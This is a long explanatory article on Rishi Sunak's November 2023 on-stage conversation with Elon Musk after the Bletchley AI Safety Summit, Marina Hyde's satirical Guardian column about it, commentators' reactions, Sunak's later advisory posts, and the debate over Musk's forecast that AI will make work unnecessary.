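# Marina Hyde's Guardian column on Rishi Sunak's conversation with Elon Musk

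## The Lancaster House conversation and the columnist who mocked it

On the evening of 2 November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister of the United Kingdom, interviewed Elon Musk on stage at Lancaster House, a government mansion in London. Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and a year earlier he had bought the social network Twitter, which he renamed X. The interview came at the end of the AI Safety Summit, the British government's two-day meeting at Bletchley Park. Marina Hyde, then a Guardian columnist, satirised it in a comment piece. People still disagree about whether Sunak deferred too much to technology billionaires and whether Musk was right to forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) will end the need for work.

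The Bletchley summit brought governments and AI companies together to discuss the dangers of the most advanced systems. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society a week earlier, Sunak (2023) called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and presented work on its risks as the way to secure its benefits. Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, noted that the guests included Kamala Harris, the US vice president, and the heads of leading AI companies. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which, according to Seal (2023), warned that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm.

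The second day produced an agreement on testing new models, but accounts differ on how strong it was. The Press Association, in LBC's *Sunak branded ‘out of touch’ for saying people should give up pay* (2023), reported that companies had promised not to release models until they had been tested for safety. Forrest (2023), in *Sunak clashes with Elon Musk*, called the agreement voluntary, and Sunak said on stage that governments should "ideally" test models before release. He had set up the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, to do that testing. When reporters pressed him on the lack of binding rules, he said regulation should wait for evidence. Labour, then in opposition, wanted legal requirements immediately.

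### The room and the broadcast

Sunak returned to London for the interview. A Reuters report on TechCentral describes a small stage in a gilded room and an invited audience of "dozens" of business leaders. *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will reach 'a point where no job is needed'* (Villegas, 2023) puts the attendance at more than 300. Priya Lakhani, founder of the education company Century Tech, introduced the two men, according to City AM's *X owner Elon Musk tells PM Rishi Sunak*.

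Journalists could watch but were not allowed to ask questions. The New Statesman writer sat with the rest of the press in the back rows on one side. According to the caption to the BBC's *'There will come a point when no job is needed'*, guests from the technology industry got to ask questions, and Downing Street kept television cameras out and released its own footage. The New Statesman reported that X held the exclusive broadcast rights and that other channels could take their pictures from there. If both accounts are right, the government filmed a public event and gave the first showing to a company Musk owned.

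X did not show the conversation live either. City AM told readers to expect the stream at 9pm, after the event. Someone asked Sunak beforehand whether he had avoided a livestream for fear of what Musk might say. According to the Press Association's report on BreakingNews.ie (2023), he replied that Musk had talked about AI for a long time and that he was delighted to have him at the summit. This did not answer the question, and the fear would have been reasonable, since Musk had in an earlier live interview accused a BBC reporter of lying.

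The conversation lasted 50 minutes, according to LBC and Villegas, though IoT World Today's *Elon Musk Calls AI Force for Good at AI Safety Summit* describes it as an hour long.

### What the two men said

Skeptic, an American magazine, published an edited transcript of the first part of the conversation in June 2024. Its editors describe their changes as minor, but they did more than remove stumbles. In the transcript, Musk says he has been "somewhat concerned" about AI for quite a while. Henshall (2023), in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*, quotes the phrase as "somewhat of a Cassandra", after the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed. The transcript also omits Sunak's remark that work gives people purpose, which is preserved in a three-minute clip of the recording on Dailymotion. This omission matters more because it removes one of the few moments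 when Sunak disagreed with Musk.

Sunak took off his jacket as they sat down, said he felt "privileged and excited" to host Musk, and quoted Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, as saying that nobody of their time had done more to push the bounds of science and innovation. The compliment led to a fair question about why a man with that record had spent a decade urging caution about AI. Musk said that he had watched each version of GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, improve on the last, and had extrapolated from there. He then thanked Sunak for the summit and predicted that people would look back on it as very important.

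Hours earlier, Musk had posted a cartoon, captioned "Sigh", in which British, American, European and Chinese leaders warn of catastrophe while each hopes to build the technology first. Henshall describes the cartoon alongside the exchange of thanks, but does not report Sunak asking about it.

Musk was more accommodating on regulation than his reputation suggested. He argued that most software needs no oversight because an app that crashes does little damage, but that government has a role when a digital intelligence beyond the human level could endanger the public. He compared that role to a referee's. He conceded that Silicon Valley companies would find it annoying, but said nobody proposes to play sport without a referee. He also said that he disagreed with fewer than one in a hundred of the regulations he met in his businesses. The New Statesman pointed out that less than a month before,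 Musk had posted that regulation was slowly strangling civilisation. Sunak passed over the obvious follow-up and asked whether governments could acquire expertise fast enough.

Musk replied that AI was improving at least fivefold a year, faster than governments are used to moving. Even without firm rules or powers of enforcement, he said, it would help a great deal if officials could see what was going on and warn the public. Sunak said he hoped to do better than that.

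Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, had objected to inviting China because its government uses AI to restrict freedom. Sunak told Musk that the decision to invite China had not been easy, then asked whether Britain should engage with China and whether China could be trusted. Musk answered only the first question. He said the objection to AI regulation he heard most often was that China would ignore the rules and take the lead, so safety measures without China were pointless. He added that Chinese leaders had taken the subject seriously when he raised it on a visit that year. Sunak did not return to the question of trust, and said he was pleased that China had signed the declaration.

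Their most technical exchange was about open-source AI models, whose files anyone can download and run. Sunak summarised both sides of the debate, that such models help innovation but also help people with bad intentions. Musk said they were six to twelve months behind the big companies' closed models. He slightly favoured openness because people can at least see what they are dealing with, but weakened this argument by adding that a model is a gigantic file of "inscrutable numbers". Nobody can read it line by line like an ordinary program, he said, so one has to run it to find out what it does. Sunak showed a grasp of the policy by using this to argue that official testers should examine models during training and before release.

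After Musk forecast a point "where no job is needed", Sunak turned to the benefits of AI. He looked forward to a personal tutor for every child. He also described at some length a plan to add AI to gov.uk, the government's website, so that a traveller who has lost a passport five hours before a flight could say so and be told what to do. Musk agreed about tutors and named companionship as another benefit. He said an AI that remembered every conversation, and had permission to read everything a person had ever written, would come to know that person better than anyone else did. It would be a real friend, he said, and would be good for one of his sons, who has trouble making friends. Sunak called the answer surprising and worth reflecting on.

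Skeptic's transcript ends there. The news reports present the remaining subjects in order of interest to readers, so the order in which the two men discussed them is uncertain.

One of Musk's concerns was humanoid robots. He said a person can escape a Tesla by running up a flight of stairs, but a robot with legs can follow, and a friendly robot might turn unfriendly after a software update. The Independent's *Elon Musk warns of humanoid robots that can ‘chase you anywhere’* shows Sunak laughing at the line about the stairs. Data Center Dynamics quotes Musk asking for a "hardwired local cutoff". If the fault could arrive over the internet, the off switch has to be in the machine itself, where no update can reach it. Sunak observed that films with this plot all end with somebody turning the robot off, and said that delegates at Bletchley had discussed physical off switches that same day.

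They also talked about how X decides what is true. Musk had cut back the staff who policed posts and relied instead on "community notes", corrections that users write and rate. In the Dailymotion cut, Sunak called this an interesting change, said that politicians also struggle to balance free speech and moderation, and invited Musk to defend the new method by asking why he thought it was better. Musk answered that human censors bring their own bias and that whoever appoints them controls information, whereas notes rest on consensus. City AM, reporting the same evening, cited a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hate speech on the platform had risen since Musk took over. Sunak's question in the clip didn't mention any such research. According to the New Statesman, Sunak described community notes as "the wisdom of the crowds".

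Sunak's remark about start-ups caused him the most trouble at home. Musk said founders need large rewards to justify their risks, and Sunak replied that the British tax system supported that. When Musk said Britain needed a "mindset change" in favour of new businesses, Sunak agreed. He wondered aloud how to bring over the culture of Silicon Valley, where people are "unafraid to give up the security of a regular pay cheque" and are comfortable with failure. He acknowledged this was hard to do overnight.

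Jonathan Ashworth, a Labour frontbencher, called Sunak out of touch. The public was living through the worst cost-of-living crisis in memory, Ashworth said, while the prime minister was telling Musk "he wishes they would give up their jobs and be ready to fail". That overstates what Sunak said, since he had spoken of people who leave a job to found a company and had not urged the public at large to resign. But people with savings can give up a regular pay cheque more easily, and in the remarks LBC reports, Sunak did not mention what a failed founder would live on.

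### What a recording can settle

A softball interview is one with easy questions and unchallenged answers. The Press Association used the word "softball" in its news report. In the surviving words, Musk's answers mostly go unchallenged. Sunak made no comment when Musk claimed to accept nearly all regulation, or when Musk did not say whether China could be trusted. The questions were more mixed, and those on open-source models and government expertise had substance. Sunak also twice stated a different view from Musk's. His tone in the recording was admiring and often amused.

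It cannot show why Sunak behaved this way. The line about tax would equally suit a prime minister seeking investment, a party leader who wanted the goodwill of X's owner before an election, or a man thinking about his next job. Commentators quickly offered the last two explanations. Daniel Zeichner, a Labour MP, later told Sunak that the world had "cringed" at his welcome for Musk, and Sunak stood by the interview, according to The Independent's *Sunak defends Elon Musk interview after MP says ‘world cringed at his fawning welcome’*. His public defence is weak evidence of what he wanted from the conversation.

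### Marina Hyde

Hyde joined the Guardian in 2000, more than two decades before the interview, and wrote about politics, culture and sport, according to *Marina Hyde*, a profile by Goalhanger, the company behind her podcast. The Royal Television Society's *Marina Hyde* lists awards for Columnist of the Year and Political Commentator of the Year, and describes her as the only woman to have been Sportswriter of the Year. She also won the Edgar Wallace Award in 2020. She has written for the screen, including the HBO comedy *The Franchise*, and presents the podcast *The Rest Is Entertainment* with the novelist and broadcaster Richard Osman.

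Hyde's political columns belong to a British tradition of treating public life as comedy. London newspapers have long employed sketch writers to write funny accounts of the day in Parliament, and Hyde told Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, that it was a shame America had none when it had so much material. She said American journalists take themselves very seriously, while British journalists know they are "scum" and so allow themselves more of a laugh. She usually wrote from a study at home but liked to travel to political events.

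Hyde's last Guardian column appeared on 2 October 2026, after 25 years by The Irish Times's count (*Marina Hyde’s last Guardian column*). She moved to her own outlet, Always On.

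## What is known of the column, and how other commentators judged the event

The only independent trace of the column found so far is a footnote in Gill's comment for the Institute for Government. Gill mentioned a suggestion that Sunak, if he lost the next election, might follow Nick Clegg to Silicon Valley. Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, had joined Facebook's owner, Meta. Gill cited a Guardian opinion piece of 3 November 2023, the day after the Lancaster House conversation, with a headline that described the prime minister as "more starry-eyed than a SpaceX telescope".

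The footnote gives no author, and no independent source found so far names Hyde. Her authorship is therefore inferred from the subject, the date and the comic headline. These could also fit another Guardian writer, such as John Crace, whom Jones (2023) paired with Hyde as the paper's political double act in *You couldn’t make it up*, a blog post about her earlier collection. Hyde is still a natural candidate because she regularly wrote comic opinion pieces about politicians.

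This account relies on the little that others wrote about the column, not on its text. Gill cited it only to show that people were talking about a Silicon Valley job, and did not say whether Hyde meant the idea as a joke, an accusation or gossip. The headline suggests mockery of a dazzled prime minister, but editors usually write newspaper headlines, so the telescope image may not be Hyde's.

No figures for the column's readers or shares have surfaced either, so its reach can't be measured. Goalhanger's profile credits Hyde with more than 650,000 followers and 5 million listeners, but those are promotional totals for all her work and don't show how many people read this one article in 2023. Gill's citation a few days later shows that the column reached at least one person who writes about government for a living.

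It is also unclear whether Hyde thought the column worth reprinting. Her collection *What Just Happened?!* came out in 2022, too early to include it. The Portobello Bookshop's *What a Time to be Alive!* page dates her next collection to 24 September 2026 and lists "Silicon Valley overlords" among its subjects. Welbooks' *What a Time to be Alive! by Marina Hyde (Signed)* adds the last days of the Tories. A piece on Sunak and Musk would suit both themes, but neither bookseller mentions one. The Sheldonian Theatre's notice of a launch event in Oxford mentions Donald Trump, Nigel Farage, Jeff Bezos's wedding and the Beckham family feud, but not Sunak's conversation with Musk. Only a contents list or a detailed review could show whether the column is included.

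### Satire as evidence

Hyde told Turvill (2022), in *Marina Hyde on the art of writing a column*, that she starts with an empty document early in the morning and normally finishes in two or three hours. That timetable would suit a piece dated Friday about an event on Thursday evening. She also said that she does not play a character in print, because she has no time to think up views other than her own. But she added that "tone is everything", and that a columnist with nothing to say can sometimes get away with it if the tone is right.

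On that account, a Hyde column is good evidence of what Hyde thought. It can also record details of a public performance that a news report leaves out, such as how eager a man looked, and readers can check the description against the recording. It is poor evidence of anything she had no way of knowing, including Sunak's career plans.

*When Rishi met Elon* (Moore, 2023), a sketch in the Independent, presents the conversation as a job interview. Sunak praises Musk in stock phrases, and Musk says little except thanks. Sunak then brings up his green card and his penthouse in Santa Monica, and Musk offers him Texas but has doubts about hiring a man who is about to lose an election. Readers could easily mistake the sketch for a parody of the actual event, but the Independent published it at 6.30pm on 2 November, before the conversation took place. Moore correctly guessed that Sunak would flatter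 Musk, but that does not mean he guessed the reason.

Jones conceded that political satire may be impotent, recalling the comedian Peter Cook's ironic remark about the Berlin cabarets that did so much to stop Hitler. He defended it on the grounds that it makes Guardian readers feel smug and keeps them a little saner. Sunak went on defending the interview, and there is no sign that the mockery changed his mind about it.

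### A complaint from left and right

Writers with very different politics thought Sunak had been too deferential. On the left, the New Statesman's writer called the interview "fawning" and was surprised that Sunak, having taken off his jacket, did not offer to buff Musk's shoes with it. *X Politics and Dystopian Tech* (2023), a comment piece on the Scottish site Bella Caledonia, likened him to a "gushing fan-boy". O'Grady (2023), in *Excited schoolboy Sunak gushes as mentor Musk warns of humanoid robot catastrophe*, emphasised that Sunak had been head boy at Winchester, an old private school. O'Grady compared him to a sixth-former who has written to a famous man on the off chance and can't believe the man turned up.

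The Spectator, a conservative weekly, was almost as critical. Evans objected to the whole exchange in *Elon and Rishi’s unseemly love-in*. His colleague Freddy Gray was gentler and found Sunak "touchingly excited". A speaker in GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* also made the school comparison, but seriously, and thought the prime minister looked like a proud student.

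This agreement carries some weight, because the commentators did not share a reason to dislike Sunak and were describing the same fifty minutes. It carries less weight than the number of commentators suggests, because those who saw a fan on stage had been hearing for several days that they would. PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"*, written before the event, quoted a Labour shadow minister calling the plan "sycophantic and desperate". Lynn's *Will Elon Musk end up humiliating Rishi Sunak?* had warned Spectator readers that the prime minister might regret his choice of guest.

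### Demeaning, banal or improper

The commentators disagreed much more about what was wrong with the event. Some thought Sunak had lowered his office. The New Statesman asked readers to imagine Joe Biden or Ursula von der Leyen behaving this way towards a controversial businessman. A columnist in The New European, a paper that grew out of opposition to Brexit, could not picture Theodore Roosevelt holding a public question-and-answer session with the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, or Margaret Thatcher interviewing the chairman of British Airways.

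The lack of a precedent shows only that the event was new. The columnist also argued that politics has become a branch of show business. He wanted progressives to learn to perform as well as the populist right does, and thought they could do so without giving up their dignity. He therefore objected to Sunak's subordinate role, not to politicians performing. He could also compare the event with Musk's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast the same week. Rogan wore a wig and talked about pizza, yet got more out of Musk on his rivals, "woke" politics and AI. Rogan did have two hours and 41 minutes, at least three times as long as Sunak.

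*Sunak’s toadying interview with Elon Musk has damaged what remains of his reputation*, an earlier piece in the same paper, The New European, treated the arrangement itself as a shock, describing it as something nobody had foreseen until the discussion began and the prime minister was the one asking the questions. That is wrong, since Moore had joked about this a few hours before.

In The Spectator Australia's *The banality of Elon’s chat with Rishi* (2023), Gray found the evening hard to enjoy and equally hard to hate. He called the talk "essentially banal", the sort of conversation about AI that everyone had been having all year. When Sunak looked forward to an AI tutor for every child, Gray noticed that he had missed Musk's underlying question of why anyone would bother to learn if machines are cleverer than any person. Gray also thought Musk's remark that "truth pays" might have opened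 a discussion of the moral basis for building intelligent machines, but the business audience's questions returned the talk to guardrails and growth equity. He doubted that any of it amounted to leadership, and thought most British people would rather be able to see a doctor.

Evans made the most serious charge. Sunak had begun by asking what a government like his should be doing, and Evans asked why a prime minister was inviting a foreign billionaire to shape British regulation before parliament had considered it. This is a weak constitutional objection, because Sunak asked for an opinion that parliament remained free to ignore, and Musk answered in favour of oversight, which a lobbyist would not normally do. Evans also wrongly placed the interview at Bletchley Park, some fifty miles from where it happened.

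Critics whom PoliticsHome interviewed before the event made a stronger version of this criticism, about access to government, which would apply even if Sunak had cross-examined Musk. Sunak had announced the conversation with a video in which the "10" on the door of Downing Street turned into the X logo. Tania Duarte, co-founder of the AI literacy group We and AI, at first took the video for a joke, and said the government was handing the seat of democracy to a private firm. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy at University College London, said that a government interested in serious policymaking would have invited different people, though he granted that ministers had begun to listen to civil society. A Savanta poll for the site found that 55 per cent of the British public thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

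### What Sunak let pass

The commentators give conflicting accounts of whether Sunak challenged Musk's predictions. Gill wrote that he let Musk's assertions about optional work and artificial friends go unchallenged. The New Statesman said he only laughed obligingly at the forecast of a jobless age of abundance. But O'Grady reported that Sunak called it a "tricky thing" and asked where people would find drive and purpose, and Evans quoted him as saying that work is good for people.

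The surviving clip shows that O'Grady and Evans are right that Sunak answered. But he questioned only whether a world without jobs would be good for people, not whether it was coming. He also did not ask where the energy and materials for all this abundance would come from, as the New Statesman's writer would have. Gill's point about friendship is better supported, since Sunak raised no objection on that subject. O'Grady has a similar example in Musk's description of X as a place devoted to truth, which Sunak did not dispute.

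Several of the critics disputed the jobs forecast, mostly by pointing to old predictions that had failed. The first New European piece observed that people had said the same about one technology or another every decade for a century. Evans remembered experts in the 1970s who expected the silicon chip to abolish manual work by 2000, and noted that humans still vacuum the carpets. He also asked why, if AI was so powerful, Musk planned to charge X users a few cents each to deter fake accounts. The failed predictions are a reason for caution about dates, but they don't show that AI resembles the earlier machines, and the fee shows only that attackers can use AI as well as defenders. Paul Taylor took the exchange more seriously in the London Review of Books the following year, writing that Musk is given to extreme pronouncements but is not alone in making unsettling predictions about AI.

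### Theories of motive

The job theory that Gill found in the Guardian was widespread that week. The London Economic reported that insiders were calling the event "the most extravagant job interview in history". One guest at a fringe meeting on the Wednesday told PoliticsHome that Sunak was lining himself up with the "tech bros" for when he lost. The column's suggestion, whatever form it took, therefore can't count as separate evidence.

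The New Statesman's writer thought that the interview did sound like a job application, since so many of Sunak's lines advertised his own policies, but suspected that he was trying to keep his existing job. Research from King's College London, published that morning, had found that 40 per cent of Conservatives who voted to leave the European Union now called themselves "anti-woke". Musk campaigned against what he called the "woke mind virus" and owned a platform with a vast audience. Sunak might have seen him as another Rupert Murdoch, a proprietor who could stir up Conservative voters. The survey does not show that Sunak had such a plan, though it makes one look sensible.

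The first New European piece rejected the job theory and offered a simpler explanation, that Sunak idolised Musk and badly wanted to meet him. It argued that no competent press adviser would have let a prime minister look so subordinate, that looking too keen puts employers off, and that Musk was too erratic to return the favour. The point about employers assumes Sunak was shrewd enough to see how he would look to one, but the same article ends by calling him no good at politics, so he might well have misjudged how to seek a job. In *How Rishi Sunak became the first Silicon Valley prime minister*, a long essay for the New Statesman, Slobodian also looked beyond the week's tactics and traced the roots of Sunak's enthusiasm for technology billionaires.

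Sunak could have had more than one of these motives, and Gill declined to choose between them. Whether or not Sunak had a job in California in mind, Gill wrote, it was telling that people now thought of one as a suitable next step for a former prime minister. Only a few years earlier, things would have looked quite different.

### The case for Sunak

Even hostile writers thought the summit itself had gone well. The first New European piece said that Sunak had been having a good few days until he added Musk, and called the document agreed at Bletchley "genuinely respectable". Gill, who found the conversation "oddly deferential", still judged the gamble a success. He counted among its results the testing agreement, the new safety institute, an international advisory panel modelled on the one for climate change, a report on the state of the science under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio,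 and further summits in South Korea and France. He wrote that two weeks earlier this would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible. He expected British influence to fade afterwards, and doubted that voters would notice any of it.

Gill also credited Sunak with optimistic coverage, saying that prime-time news focused on driverless cars and possible cancer cures instead of human obsolescence. That may be true of television, but Henshall, Villegas and the BBC all put the end of jobs, an idea from the Lancaster House conversation, in their headlines.

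There was a reasonable case for talking to Musk. Sunak told the BBC that Musk had invested in and developed AI as well as warned about it. A Conservative backbencher told PoliticsHome that the only thing worse than talking to him was not talking to him. The Labour shadow minister who called the event sycophantic agreed that, given Musk's influence, the government had to engage. Gill also noted that Musk called China's presence at the summit "essential", which helped Sunak with critics in his own party.

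Gill thought it fair to ask whether Downing Street had needed to give Musk so much control over the framing to secure the interview. So much deference was unnecessary, because by the time Sunak and Musk sat down, the countries had signed the declaration and the companies had agreed to the tests. A few harder questions would have risked little beyond annoying Musk.

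## What later evidence shows about Sunak's career and Musk's forecast

Those who saw the Lancaster House conversation as a job application expected Sunak to move to California after leaving office. He lost the July 2024 general election. Ahmed (2026), in *Rishi Sunak is giving advice to CEOs on AI*, recalls the common view that he would quit Parliament for a lucrative post near the top of a large technology company. Sunak kept denying it, but few people believed him. The Independent reported that at his last prime minister's questions as Conservative leader, he said anyone who needed him would find him in Yorkshire, where he has his constituency.

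The job theory had critics from the start. Gwynne Dyer, a columnist in The Portugal News, wrote that the video of the interview reduced him to helpless giggles, but he thought the theory unfair. Sunak didn't need a job, he argued, because his father-in-law "owns half of India", a joke about N. R. Narayana Murthy, a founder of the software company Infosys. Dyer saw Sunak as an awkward nerd who wished he were a "tech bro" himself. In the New Statesman essay, Slobodian also treated Sunak's enthusiasm as older than that week's politics.

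Sunak's wealth rules out only a financial motive, since a rich man can still want status or interesting work. Dyer's point about sincerity is harder to answer, but it doesn't rule out the job theory either, because people often apply to companies they admire.

### The posts he took

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised former British ministers on jobs they wanted to take after leaving government. ACOBA's *Sunak, Rishi* lists seven posts up to October 2025, beginning with a speakers' agency in December 2024. A visiting fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University in California, and a position at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government followed in January 2025. In July, Sunak became a senior adviser to Goldman Sachs, the bank where he was once an analyst. His posts at the technology companies Microsoft and Anthropic, which makes the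 Claude models, came last and became public in October 2025.

Sunak's jobs at Microsoft and Anthropic are both paid, part-time senior adviser roles. According to ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Microsoft, Sunak said he would give the company's leaders his view of economic and geopolitical trends and speak at its annual summit. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic describes much the same work, which Sunak compared to running an internal think tank. He said he would advise neither company on UK policy. He also said he would give his pay from both to the Richmond Project, a numeracy charity he and his wife founded. According to ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the charity, he is an unpaid trustee.

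The committee attached nearly identical conditions to the two technology jobs. For two years after leaving office, Sunak could not lobby the UK government for either company, initiate contact with it on their behalf, or advise them on government contracts. He could give them only general advice that did not conflict with his time as prime minister. Those limits expired in July 2026. The ban on using privileged information from his time in office has no end date, and as an MP he is still subject to Parliament's separate ban on paid lobbying.

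In *Rishi Sunak On AI*, an interview for PoliticsHome, Elliott (2026) described Sunak as paid to keep regulators at bay, which is close to what these terms forbade him to do in Britain. The interview also mentions Sunak's meetings with two Labour technology secretaries, and Ahmed wrote that the Labour government was regularly in touch. None of this necessarily broke the rules, which barred him from starting a conversation on the companies' behalf but allowed ministers to contact him.

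### Why the jobs don't settle the motive

ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably think Sunak had taken specific decisions in office in anticipation of the Microsoft job, or that the Anthropic job was a reward for favours he had done in office. But it noted that some of his policies might have helped both companies indirectly.

This clears him of less than it seems to, because the committee relied on what Sunak, the Cabinet Office and the two companies told it, and it examined decisions, whereas the complaint about Lancaster House concerned his manner. Its records are also inconsistent or unclear in places. The Anthropic letter records one meeting between Sunak and the company, at a round table in May 2023, but the Microsoft letter lists a meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind in April of that year, which is either a second meeting or a wrong date. The Microsoft letter also places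 the announcement of Microsoft's £2.5 billion investment at the Bletchley summit in one passage and at a separate investment summit in another. It lists a contact between Sunak and Tesla, SpaceX and X on 2 November 2023, about AI safety and regulation, but doesn't make clear whether this was the public conversation or a private meeting on the same day.

Sunak's later job is little evidence of his motive in the conversation with Musk, because he would have been about as likely to get it without that motive. He had a Stanford business degree, had worked in finance for 14 years and had hosted the first global AI summit, so AI companies had reason to want him however he had behaved towards Musk. He told ACOBA that Anthropic approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition in November 2024, a year after the conversation. That is his own account, but nobody has published evidence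 of an earlier approach.

The employers don't fit the theory very well either. Musk had launched an AI company, xAI, and Sunak went to work for two of its competitors. (Microsoft competes partly through OpenAI, in which it is the largest investor.) Sunak may have been advertising himself to the whole industry through its most famous member, but almost any technology job would fit that version of the theory, so these two jobs would be weak evidence for it.

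The 2023 prediction was partly right. Two American technology companies hired Sunak, and he has a fellowship in California. But he stayed in Parliament and, if he has kept his word to ACOBA, makes no money from either company.

### "No job is needed"

Sunak brought up employment at Lancaster House. His party was pressing him to get more people into work, and according to Forrest he told Musk that AI taking jobs was "still a concern". *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* (Taylor, 2023) gives the fullest version of the reply. Musk said that AI would become smarter than the smartest human and that eventually nobody would need a job, though people could have one for personal satisfaction. They would receive a "universal high income" instead of a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whether or not they work. He thought this would be an equaliser, since everyone would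 have access to the technology.

In Forrest's report, Musk predicts that a "magic genie" would bring about this future. Taylor's longer quotation shows that Musk meant the genie as a warning. He said that stories about wish-granting genies usually end badly and that people should be careful what they wish for. He still thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one.

Sunak answered that work gives people meaning, as several reporters noted. He also conceded that the subject made people anxious, recommended that they think of AI as a "co-pilot", and said that excellent education was the best way to prepare for a changing jobs market. Musk had just described AI that would need no human workers, and in the reported exchange Sunak never said why he expected it to assist people instead.

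Musk predicted that AI would be able to do every job, that everyone would then be well off, and that people would find meaning without work. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and one could be true even if the next is false.

### Could AI do every job, and by when?

Musk gave no date in the exchange that Taylor and Forrest report, so his forecast could not be tested. He later said at an investment forum in Washington in November 2025 that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years (Fortune, 2026). On a podcast on 30 November, he said this would happen in less than 20 years, and perhaps in as few as 10 or 15, according to *Forget the four-day workweek, Elon Musk predicts you won’t have to work* (Coacci, 2025). These forecasts put the date between 2035 and 2045.

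Later evidence counts against Dyer's doubts about the technology. In 2023 he wrote that there was no evidence that software with general, human-level abilities was any closer than it had been five or ten years earlier. In 2026 Elliott wrote that AI models reliably replicate many, if not most, of the tasks that many knowledge workers do.

Musk's case is weaker for physical work. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune that she expected full automation eventually but doubted his dates. AI software has been getting cheaper quickly. Fortune cited a drop in the price of a million tokens, the small chunks of text AI companies charge for, from $10 to $2.50 in a year. Robots remain expensive, and each tends to do only a narrow range of tasks well. Marinescu added that people have been improving machines for two centuries, and that progress in an old technology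 usually gets harder. Musk wants most of Tesla's value to come from its humanoid robot, Optimus, whose production had been repeatedly delayed.

Marinescu also doubted the dates because workplaces were adopting AI more slowly than people had expected. Fortune also cited the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, which found in October 2025 that AI had caused no discernible disruption to the broader labour market since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. That finding is now more than a year old, and disruption in one part of the market may not show up in a figure for the whole.

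The more worrying signs are for people not yet hired. The Spectator Australia's *Is AI really taking young people's jobs?* (2026) reported that British graduate vacancies on the job site Adzuna fell to 8,383 in June 2026, down 46 per cent in a year. In a Lancaster University survey of 1,000 business leaders, a third said their firms had cut entry-level jobs. But vacancies peaked in 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't have started the decline. McPhail, in the Spectator, pointed to other causes. Retail and hospitality had lost 226,000 jobs since 2023, most of which AI does not obviously threaten. The government had also raised employers' National Insurance, a tax on wages, by £25 billion.

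Sunak has become more pessimistic. In April 2026 he told the BBC that graduates' fears were "justified" and that company bosses had privately admitted to hiring fewer young people, according to HR Grapevine's *Ex-PM Rishi Sunak warns AI is 'flattening' entry-level jobs market* (2026). His account of what the bosses said is second-hand, and he advises two AI companies, but it agrees with the Lancaster survey.

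Sunak gave Elliott two reasons for thinking that AI might differ from earlier technologies, which in time created more jobs than they destroyed. The first was speed. Electricity took about 70 years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months, so jobs might disappear before new ones arrive. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because signing up for a website is much easier than wiring a house, and a technology can gain users without replacing workers. His second reason, breadth, is better. Workers displaced by a machine used to be able to move into trades it did not affect. If AI affects most trades at once, they may have nowhere to go. Sunak told Elliott he wished he had talked to the country more about this as prime minister, though when he had the opportunity at Lancaster House, he described AI as a co-pilot.

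### Who would be well off?

Most people receive their share of what an economy produces as wages, so even if Musk is right and machines can do everything, it doesn't follow that everyone gets a high income.

Suppose a hundred people live in an economy that produces 100 units a year. Wages make up 60 of these, and the ten people who own the machines get the other 40. If the machines then take over all the work and raise output to 1,000 units, wages fall to zero and each owner receives 100. Average income rises from 1 unit to 10, but ninety people have no income. They can get one only through taxes on the owners, a stake in the machines, or charity.

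Musk's remark about an equaliser doesn't solve this, because access to an AI system is different from owning the robots, land and power stations that turn its answers into goods. His better argument is that if machines make goods for almost nothing, even a small payment would buy a comfortable life, so sharing would cost the owners little. That would make a high income for all affordable, but someone would still have to pay for it.

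American healthcare illustrates the gap. At the White House on 29 September 2026, Musk said that with robots and superintelligence, everyone in the world could have better medical care than he gets now. A reporter called out that they wouldn't if they had no job. *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares Musk's promise with current figures. American health spending was $14,775 per person in 2024, nearly double the average in similarly wealthy nations, yet Americans die about 3.7 years younger. About 26.7 million had no health insurance at any point in the previous year. The United States already has plenty of advanced medicine but has difficulty getting it to people.

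Musk replied to the reporter that jobs have always changed. *Elon Musk* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that he gave the example of human computers, clerks who filled whole buildings doing calculations by hand before electronic machines replaced them. This reassuring example does not fit his 2023 forecast that AI would be able to do everything. The clerks could find other work because the machines could only calculate, but an AI that could do everything would leave no other work to find.

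On 16 April 2026 Musk posted that the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI was a universal high income, paid through cheques from the federal government. This is a universal basic income with larger payments. Musk had presented such an income to Sunak as a consequence of the technology, but he was now proposing a policy that a legislature would have to pass and fund. He added that the cheques would not cause inflation, because output would grow much faster than the money supply. That would hold if output grew before the money was paid out, and if people did not spend it on things that robots can't produce more of, such as land in a good location. A basic-income scholar replied in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026) that the prediction was possible but naive and oversimplified.

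Others have been more willing to discuss who pays. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, as saying that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, many people will probably need long-term income support. Amodei suggested taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax. Sam Altman of OpenAI no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough on their own, and prefers public funds that would give citizens a share in AI wealth. *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in Britain, the minister Jason Stockwood called for a universal basic income to cushion job losses from AI. Samuel Solomon, a labour economist at Temple University, warned in Fortune that finding the political will for such a scheme is a separate problem from showing that people need it.

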